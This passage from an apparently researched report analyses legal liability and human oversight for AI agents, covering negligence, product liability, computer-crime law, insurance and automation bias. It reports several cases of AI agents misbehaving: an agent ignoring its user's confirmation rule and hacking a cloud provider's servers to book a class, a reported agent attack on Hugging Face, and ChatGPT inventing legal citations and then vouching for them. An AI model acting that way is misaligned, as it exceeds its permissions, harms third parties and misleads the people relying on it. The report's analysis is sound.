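In all five positions, the risk penalty makes up most of the AI system's cost, yet AI is still cheaper than a person. To protect the chief executive's job, the penalty would have to be about $354,000, nearly twice what Banerjee and Singh assume. This fits poorly with their claim that accountability keeps people in senior roles by making AI more expensive there.

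Banerjee and Singh reach a different ranking by multiplying the savings in each position by a score for how feasible it is to replace the person. The score is 1 for managers and 0.25 for the chief executive, which makes managers the most likely to lose their jobs. But these scores are only illustrative. The chief executive is relatively safe in the example because she is assumed to be harder to replace, not because of the cost of missing accountability.

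The model also implies that controls that make AI agents safer, such as better audits and clearer liability rules, reduce the deployer's risk and so make it cheaper to replace people.

Its most important limitation is that it counts only the risks that the organization bears. Suppose an AI agent could cause $20 million of harm to strangers, and its deployer has $5 million in assets. The deployer can lose only $5 million, so its calculation leaves out the other $15 million. The lack of accountability therefore makes replacing a clerk with an AI agent more expensive only to the extent that someone can make the company pay for what the agent does.

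## How liability is divided among developers, deployers and users

People harmed by an AI agent can seek compensation through several legal routes, each of which requires different proof and can hold different parties liable. The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), so claimants there mostly rely on rules that courts and legislatures made for people and products. Singapore is in a similar position.

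### The class-booking case

The Business Times' example of an assistant that hacks a server to book a class comes from IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper published in May. The paper records the views of a working group of lawyers, academics, officials, and people from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

In the full version, Alice uses an agent from company Y, which built it on another developer's model. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may do unexpected things and make the user responsible for its actions. Alice keeps her card details and other personal data in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and lets the agent read it. With every task, she tells the agent to check with her before it buys anything or opens sensitive data she hasn't already approved.

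The agent breaks into Z's servers to book her class at midnight. This prolongs Z's maintenance outage and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. Z and the people who lost money want compensation.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who might have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and a foreseeable type of loss that the carelessness caused | The model's developer, Y or Alice |
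| Product liability | A defect that caused a kind of damage the law covers | The model's developer or Y |
| Vicarious liability | An employee's wrong in the course of her work | Y, if one of its employees was at fault |
| Computer-crime law | Intentional access without authorization | Probably nobody |
| Contract | A broken promise to the claimant | Alice, if she has a contract with Z |

### Negligence

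To win a negligence claim, Z would first have to show that the defendant owed it a *duty of care*. In Singapore, this requires both foreseeable harm and a close enough relationship between the parties. Y had no dealings with Z, and if Y owed Z a duty, it might owe one to everyone whose computer its agent could reach. A possible answer is that companies sell agents for large-scale use and already have to keep fixing security flaws in their products. The working group thought such a duty would still need limits.

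Z must then show that the defendant took too little care, which depends on what each party could control. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal actions, and could have disclosed how often it failed to ask for confirmation. Y could have tested the finished agent for the same faults. The company that supplied the browser tool is harder to blame, because the tool correctly carried out the model's clicks. The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She put a safeguard in every prompt, and having to stay up to watch the agent would have defeated the purpose of using it.

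The carelessness must also have caused the loss. The agent's stated reasoning mentions Alice's instruction and sets it aside, which suggests that a better prompt would have made no difference. But stated reasoning can be incomplete. To trace the fault to the model or to Y's software, Z would need training data and code that the companies prefer to keep secret. Some members of the group thought it might be impossible to find out what went wrong. Others replied that courts have always had to deal with missing evidence and shared fault.

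Finally, the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of loss, but not necessarily exactly how it would happen. A company may not expect its trading agent to steal from other users' accounts, but it can expect the agent to lose money. Z's claim may therefore depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. Financial loss is easy to foresee from an agent with a credit card, but damage from a cyberattack is harder to foresee. The group thought hacking was arguably an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant.

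That argument has weakened since May. OpenAI attributes its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". After that, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could foresee a break-in. But even if everyone involved takes reasonable care, the agent could still hack the server, and negligence law would then leave the loss with Z and the people whose data leaked.

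### California's AB 316

In California, Y also could not argue in defence that the agent acted on its own. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from asserting as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

California's AB 316 changes less than it seems to. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill, no defendant was known to have won by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and claimants would still have to prove every element of their case. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about the AI system. The final text addresses this concern by allowing other defences, including evidence on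 causation and foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was at fault.

If Z sued in California, then, Y could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided by itself to hack the servers. Y could still use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the hack. The law is most useful when several companies blame the software, because it requires the court to divide the fault among people and companies.

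### Product liability

Product liability does not generally require proof of carelessness. If a new kettle explodes, the injured buyer has to show that it was defective and that the defect hurt her, but not who made a mistake at the factory. In the United States, claims about a product's design are often closer to negligence claims, because many courts ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

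US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product at all. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over the Florida teenager's death, gave an early answer for AI. In May 2025 she allowed product liability claims about the design of the chatbot app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let the boy's mother pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed this reasoning.

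Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill that would classify AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

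The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds all the evidence. A court can order the company to disclose it, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer, and neither can use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, which might protect OpenClaw's volunteer contributors.

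Yet the directive would do little for the victims in the class-booking case. Only individuals can claim under it, so Z cannot. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally, but not for a leak of private data alone or a purely financial loss. If the agent had erased somebody's family photographs, that person might have a claim.

Singapore has no comparable law for AI, and IMDA's group discussed whether it should adopt some form of strict liability, which is liability without fault. Some members compared an agent that does something unexpected to the water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from 1868 about a reservoir that flooded a neighbouring mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay because something dangerous had escaped from his land. Other members doubted that AI agents count as dangerous things in this sense.

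Supporters of strict liability argued that it would spare victims from having to trace a fault through several companies. One proposal would have a designated company pay the victim first and recover the money from the others later. Opponents worried about unlimited claims, since an AI agent can spread harm much further than an ordinary household product can. A compromise would cap liability or limit strict liability to high-risk uses.

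If testing prevents accidents, a company that tests its agent thoroughly pays for fewer of them, so it has a reason to test even if it is treated the same as a company that doesn't. Another objection was that equal treatment would weaken this incentive. That is true only if testing doesn't prevent accidents, or if the company is too poor to pay for the accidents it causes.

### Employers and vendors

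*Vicarious liability* is an employer's duty to pay for its employees' wrongs. It applies even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a legal wrong and that the wrong was closely enough connected with the employee's job. If one of Y's engineers had carelessly switched off a safeguard, Z could try to hold Y vicariously liable.

Software is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong, so Z cannot base a claim on the agent's conduct alone. If a human secretary had broken into the server, Z could have sued the secretary and perhaps her employer. With a software agent, Z has to find a person or company that did something wrong. Treating the agent as its user's tool takes a defence away from the user, but it doesn't establish that the user did anything wrong. A legislature could change this by making deployers liable whenever an agent does something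 that would be a legal wrong if an employee did it.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how the law can sometimes apply to a software vendor instead of the company that uses the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

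US discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley proceed with a claim that Workday was such an agent because employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. He alleged that its software did more than apply the employers' own criteria. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. Workday is a company and therefore a legal person, so the argument does not depend on giving software any legal status.

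The theory would not help Z, since it relies on the wording of employment statutes. But it matters to vendors because it suggests they can become liable for a decision by taking over the work of making it, even if the customer formally has the final say.

### Computer-crime law and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Most hacking laws apply to people who meant to break in. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Offenders face criminal penalties, and anyone who loses at least $5,000 can also sue them.

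A court applying the act to an AI agent first has to decide who accessed the computer. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first federal appeals court ruling on this question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI off the Amazon store. Perplexity refused to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. In March 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

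The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read this to mean a person. They considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced". Only the user's browser had contacted Amazon's computers, so the user had accessed them, not Perplexity. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals just for using an AI browser.

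The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and a court could rule differently on a product whose own servers contact the website. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service through contract law. The decision concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the case continues. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal, as FindLaw (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

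A court applying this reasoning would find that Alice accessed Z's servers if the agent worked through her browser. But she was asleep and had told the agent to ask first, so she didn't intend to break in. If the agent ran on Y's servers, the court might find that Y accessed Z's servers, but Y didn't intend to break in either. There may therefore be no crime, even though a human assistant who did the same thing could go to prison.

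### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close this gap. It was still only a proposal in early November. The government-technology news site MeriTalk describes different tests for the two kinds of company involved:

- An *operator* is liable if it knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
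- A *developer* is liable, in both criminal and civil law, if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. Hawley argues the bill would give AI companies "every incentive" to make their products safe, and Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

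The operator's test is hard to apply because recklessness normally means that a person knowingly took a serious risk, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for an agent to be reckless. If a court looked at the operator's state of mind instead, Alice probably wouldn't be liable, because she told the agent to ask. A company might be liable if it gave an agent its passwords after several earlier break-ins.

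The developer's test is easier to meet. A model that writes software well can usually find flaws in it too, so most leading developers have reason to know that their agents could hack. Almost every case would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. Courts often decide that question in negligence suits, but under the bill a developer could face criminal penalties. It could be convicted without intending a break-in or even knowing that one was likely.

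The strongest objection to the bill applies only to its criminal part. Keith's *Panel* (2026) reports that participants in a Washington discussion in October 2026 warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. They also noted that some statutes allow criminal liability for recklessness. Developers who fear prosecution might also withhold models that security researchers need to find flaws. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules, arguing that they could hinder American technology.

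The civil part is easier to defend, since it mostly requires developers to take precautions that negligence law may already require. It would help a claimant like Z by removing the need to prove intent. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help someone who lost money because an agent paid a forged invoice.

### "Solely responsible"

Congress is considering whether to make AI companies liable, but some of them are using contracts to avoid liability. Dickinson Wright describes a major provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

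Contracts are a sensible way to divide a known risk between companies that can bargain. For example, a company whose AI agent orders goods, and whose staff review the orders once a week, can negotiate a right to cancel any order within seven days. But a small business or a consumer usually has to accept the provider's terms. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with the whole risk. Singapore and other jurisdictions limit unfair disclaimers, but it is unclear how far those limits protect the user of an AI agent.

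In the class-booking case, contract law mostly works against Alice. Y's terms make her responsible for the agent. If she is Z's customer and Z's terms forbid her from bypassing its security, Z might also sue her for breach of contract, usually without having to prove she was careless.

A contract between Y and Alice does not take away the rights of people whose data leaked, because under the doctrine of *privity* a contract generally gives rights and duties only to those who made it. But privity also means that if Y had promised the model's developer that a person would approve every risky action, the victims generally couldn't enforce that promise.

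Suppose the furniture company's agent hacks a stranger's server and does $300,000 of damage. The stranger can sue the agent's provider for negligence, whatever the furniture company agreed to in its contract with the provider. If that contract includes an *indemnity*, a promise to repay the provider for such claims, the provider can then demand the $300,000 from the furniture company, but it can collect only what the company has. If the company has only $100,000, the provider must pay the other $200,000 itself.

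Disclaimers can still affect outsiders indirectly. IMDA's group noted that a court may consider them when deciding whether a company owed anyone a duty of care, or how far the duty went. A court should be slow to let a company reduce what it owes one person by publishing a warning to another, which would be an odd result.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

A legislature can also name the accountable party before anything goes wrong, as the UK did for self-driving cars in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government must authorize a car before it can legally drive itself, and each authorized car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company responsible for how the car drives. This company will often be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must be reputable and have enough money.

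If the car runs a red light while driving itself, regulators can demand information from the company, fine it, order it to fix the cause and suspend the authorization. Withholding safety information from regulators can be a crime. The act requires the government to set safety principles under which these cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The person in the driver's seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, she generally commits no offence if it speeds or drives dangerously. She must still make sure the car is insured, and take over if it signals her to and gives her enough time.

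Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim doesn't have to find the fault in the software, and the insurer is much better placed than the victim to argue with a manufacturer. IMDA's group considered a similar arrangement, in which one company pays first.

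The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the 2024 act fully in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. The act's approach would also be hard to apply to an agent like Alice's. A car has a number plate and one main job, and regulators can compare it with human drivers. A general-purpose agent can do almost anything a person can do at a computer, so it is much harder to decide in advance whether it is safe enough. Lawmakers could start with agents that do narrower jobs, such as paying invoices.

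### Compulsory insurance

Drivers in most countries have to buy insurance, so the victim of a crash can collect damages even if the driver has no money. Requiring insurance for AI agents would address the judgment-proof problem in the same way. It could also make agents safer if insurers inspected them and charged careful companies less.

Experts at the October discussion Keith describes considered a model from nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each US nuclear power plant carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators must contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion.

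The experts pointed out that AI risks are difficult to price because the technology changes quickly and insurers may have little relevant history to learn from. They also noted that different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities. Shared vulnerabilities can bankrupt an insurer even if it has estimated the average loss correctly.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year that its AI agent will cause a $1 million loss. The insurer pays out $10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million in one year. But if every company uses the same model and a single flaw makes all the agents fail together, the insurer will pay $1 billion in one year out of 100, on average, and nothing in the rest. It would then need $1 billion in reserve instead of $20 million, and would have to charge its customers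 for holding the extra money. A government could cap the insurer's losses, but then victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

Insurance can also weaken deterrence. If the premium is the same whatever precautions a company takes, the company has less reason to take any. And some operators won't buy insurance even if the law requires it, especially those as hard to identify as the one behind the OpenClaw agent. British motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund could cover harm done by agents that nobody can trace. Model developers would be the obvious contributors, because they are far fewer than operators and easier to find.

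## When a human overseer can answer for an AI system

An insurer can pay for the harm an AI agent does, but it can't explain why nobody stopped the agent. Many companies expect that explanation from an *overseer*, a person who watches an AI system, approves its actions or can stop it. In the third version of the furniture company's story, the overseer is the clerk who clicked "approve" on the $40,000 payment.

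The clerk can answer for the payment only if she could decide for herself whether to approve it. To do that, she needed *information* that could reveal the mistake. If her screen showed the supplier's name and the amount but not that the account number was new, even a careful clerk would have approved the payment. She also needed the *competence* to know that a new account number can be a sign of fraud, enough *time* to check it, and the *power to refuse without penalty*. If her supervisor scolded her for holding up payments, or her bonus depended on how many she cleared, her approval is weak evidence that she thought the payment was right.

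Even small obstacles can discourage an overseer from refusing an AI system's suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A company that lets its clerk approve with one click but makes her fill in a form to refuse therefore steers her toward approval.

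If the clerk lacked one of these things, she can still explain what she did, but whoever designed her job should answer for what was missing. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, likewise says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake."

Another of ITPro's interviewees suggests that a person who approves 99% of an AI system's proposals is probably a rubber stamp. A high approval rate is a useful warning sign, but if the system is right 99.5% of the time, a careful reviewer will approve about 99.5% of its proposals. A better test is to slip in some known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by showing images of fake weapons on the X-ray screen.

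### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 14 applies to the developer, which the act calls the provider, and Article 26 applies to the deployer.

| What the overseer needs | Article 14: the developer's design | Article 26: the deployer's duties |
|---|---|---|
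| Information | She can understand the system's abilities and limits, and interpret its output | Follow the instructions for use and monitor the system |
| Competence | She can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | Choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Time | Not mentioned | Give overseers "the necessary support" |
| Power to refuse | She can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system | Give overseers the necessary authority |

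The articles cover competence and authority well but are weak on time and penalties. "Support" could include enough staff to do the reviews, but the act sets no minimum. It also doesn't expressly protect an overseer whose employer punishes her for using her authority too often. Vicente and Matute (2026) similarly object in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* that current laws require human supervision without defining the criteria it should meet. One of the act's few specific rules is that, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

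Neither article applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the act lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Even then, the articles probably wouldn't apply to the furniture company's agent, because paying invoices isn't on the list.

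### How much one overseer can check

Suppose a bank's AI agent decides 600 small-loan applications an hour, and a loan officer oversees it. If a proper review takes two minutes, she can review 30 an hour, which is 5% of the decisions. The bank would need 20 loan officers to review them all, and paying them might cost more than the agent saves.

If the bank has one loan officer, it can have her approve every decision, review a random sample, or review only the cases that software flags as suspicious. Suppose 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, or six an hour, and she recognizes every error in a case she properly reviews. Suppose also that the software flags 30 cases an hour and that these include 80% of the errors.

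| Method | Errors she stops per hour | What she can honestly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 600, at six seconds each | Few, if any | Having approved decisions she didn't review |
| Review 30 at random | 0.3 | Those 30 decisions, and an estimate of the overall error rate |
| Review 30 flagged cases | 4.8 | Those 30 decisions |

A loan officer who approves everything may still be at fault if she could have objected to the workload and didn't. But the manager who gave her six seconds per decision is more to blame, since no loan officer could have done the job properly in that time.

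Sampling stops few errors, but it is a good way to measure how common they are. If an overseer reviews 240 of 4,800 decisions in an eight-hour day and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.25%. That still allows up to 60 wrong decisions a day, and she couldn't tell most applicants that anyone had checked their cases.

Flagging stops 16 times as many errors as sampling in this example, but it can miss whole kinds of error. A rule that flags unusually large loans won't find discrimination, because each rejection may look reasonable on its own and the pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants. Whoever chose the rule therefore has to answer for the 570 decisions the loan officer never sees. Flagging too many cases is also a mistake. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes "alert fatigue", in which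 people who receive excessive warnings begin to ignore them.

The bank can combine the two methods by having her review 25 flagged cases and five randomly chosen unflagged ones each hour. Over 20 working days, she would check 800 unflagged decisions. If all 800 were right, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of unflagged decisions were wrong, and the bank would have evidence to defend its flagging rule.

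### Automation bias

The calculation assumed that the loan officer recognizes every error in a case she reviews, but people often miss errors when a machine has already suggested an answer. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It produces errors of *omission*, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, and errors of *commission*, in which they follow the machine's suggestion despite better evidence against it.

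The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds in a study for NASA, which she reports in *Automation*. In the study, 80 students watched gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to act. These students knew the aid could be wrong and their instruments were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, while the students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

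These students underestimated the aid. They thought it reported about 81% of events, when it reported 94%. The aid helped them overall, since they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. So an organization may be right to use such a system even though its overseers will miss some of the system's mistakes.

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that accountability reduced the bias in another simulated flight task. Participants made fewer errors of both kinds if they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

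Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tried to make pilots feel accountable in a flight simulation, but this had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may mean that feeling accountable helps, or only that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. An employer can't assume that people will feel accountable because their job description says they are.

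### Recent tests of automation bias

More recent experiments show that training and experience don't remove the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and deliberately got 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures don't show how often radiologists err with a real product. But if the loan officer also missed about half of the errors she was shown, then with flagging she would stop 2.4 an hour instead of 4.8.

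In a trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked on six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. Doctors who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received correct ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but the trial tested the doctors' ability to notice mistakes, which a newer model wouldn't necessarily improve.

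The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who earned more by working fast and had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. The radiologists and doctors are important counterexamples, but the survey is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to a bank's loan officers.

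It is less clear whether stronger incentives help with current AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which access to misleading AI advice cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9% and the share willing to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3%. Paying people for correct answers barely helped, but payment differs from having to justify oneself to a forum. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) registered an experiment that separates three parts of accountability: who takes the blame, whether someone monitors the AI, and whether users can challenge it.

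Other remedies have had some success. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI system. Telling people that the system was wrong 20% of the time made them less likely to follow its mistakes than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But people who got a warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

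A more demanding remedy is to have the overseer decide before she sees the AI system's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced overreliance, although people preferred designs that didn't require it. It also takes longer, because the overseer has to work out each case herself, so the loan officer could reasonably do it for 30 cases an hour but not for 600.

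### Who people blame

People may blame an overseer for a mistake even if she had no fair chance to catch it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people hold a worker more responsible when her teammate is an AI system than when her teammate is human.

They ran four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake with loan applications, with no hint about which member had caused it. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the worker. Some imagined being the worker, while others judged someone else. In the table, *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8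 large.

| Study (participants) | The team's mistake | Worker judged | Score with AI teammate | Score with human teammate | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602) | Falsified financial information | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296) | Loans that borrowers couldn't afford | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
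| 4 (601) | Discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the worker with the AI teammate, even when they were that worker themselves. The second study suggests that a little under half of this effect arose because people thought the AI system had less freedom to choose its actions than a human colleague would.

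Nyilasy and colleagues argue that a 50–50 split would have been the rational answer, since participants had no evidence against either teammate. That is debatable, because someone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything might reasonably give the worker all 100 points and see an average of 65 as low. Participants also couldn't assign points to the developer or to the bank that had put the team together, so the studies can't show whether people would blame the worker if they could blame the company instead.

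The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all the scenarios were about bank loans. Still, the effect appeared in all four, which gives organizations a reason to record who controlled what before anything goes wrong.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can protect a technological system by taking the blame for failures they had limited control over, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

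People often apply her term to the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

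The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its report in 2019. The car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely watched the videos that showed whether operators were paying attention. The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision among the contributing factors.

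Vasquez and Uber faced different consequences. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family, and it sold its self-driving business in 2020. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

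Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she had some control. She could have watched the road, and she had the competence and authority to brake. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* recounts the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with the monitoring role to which they are least suited. Uber could have expected some operators to lose attention after hours in which the car needed no help, and it removed the second person who might have noticed.

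The criminal case is therefore unfair mainly because it stopped at Vasquez. A fairer outcome would have held her to account for looking away, and separately held the managers to account for relying on one person's unbroken attention. (The UK's Automated Vehicles Act wouldn't protect a test driver like Vasquez, because its protection covers only authorized cars.)

### Lawyers and invented citations

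Lawyers who file AI-invented citations in court have a much weaker excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but said existing rules made them responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

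A lawyer checking a citation faces few of the difficulties of Vasquez's job. He can look up the case in a legal database in a few minutes before he files, he knows from his training what to look for, and he is free to leave the case out. He doesn't have to understand how the model works or stay alert for hours in case it fails. Blaming him doesn't shield anyone who was better placed to catch the mistake. Using a product made for lawyers is also a weak defence. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such products gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time.

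The legal scholar Damien Charlotin maintains a public list of such cases. Around the end of May 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129. On October 10, 2026, the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, whether or not a lawyer was sanctioned. Some of these parties represented themselves, and they may have had no access to a legal database and no training in using one. Judges have good reason to treat them more leniently than lawyers. The list leaves out invented citations that no court noticed.

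The increase in cases is discouraging for anyone who hopes that punishing overseers will cure automation bias. The programmer Simon Willison recalls in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) that he expected the publicity around the New York case to deter other lawyers. The rate of carelessness may have fallen even as the number of cases rose, because lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023 and judges know what to look for. But the threat of a sanction may not make lawyers check citations they already trust, since they don't expect to be sanctioned for them.

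Courts and law firms could rely less on lawyers' vigilance by having software look up every citation before a document is filed. That would catch most invented cases, though a lawyer would still have to read the real ones to check whether they support the argument.

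## Whether an AI system or a human-AI group could answer for itself

When nobody involved with an AI system can fairly answer for what it does, one option is to let the system answer for itself. If the furniture company's agent hacked someone's server, the victim could then sue the agent, much as she can now sue the company. The law would have to change, and the agent would also need several things that companies have.

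### What an AI system would need

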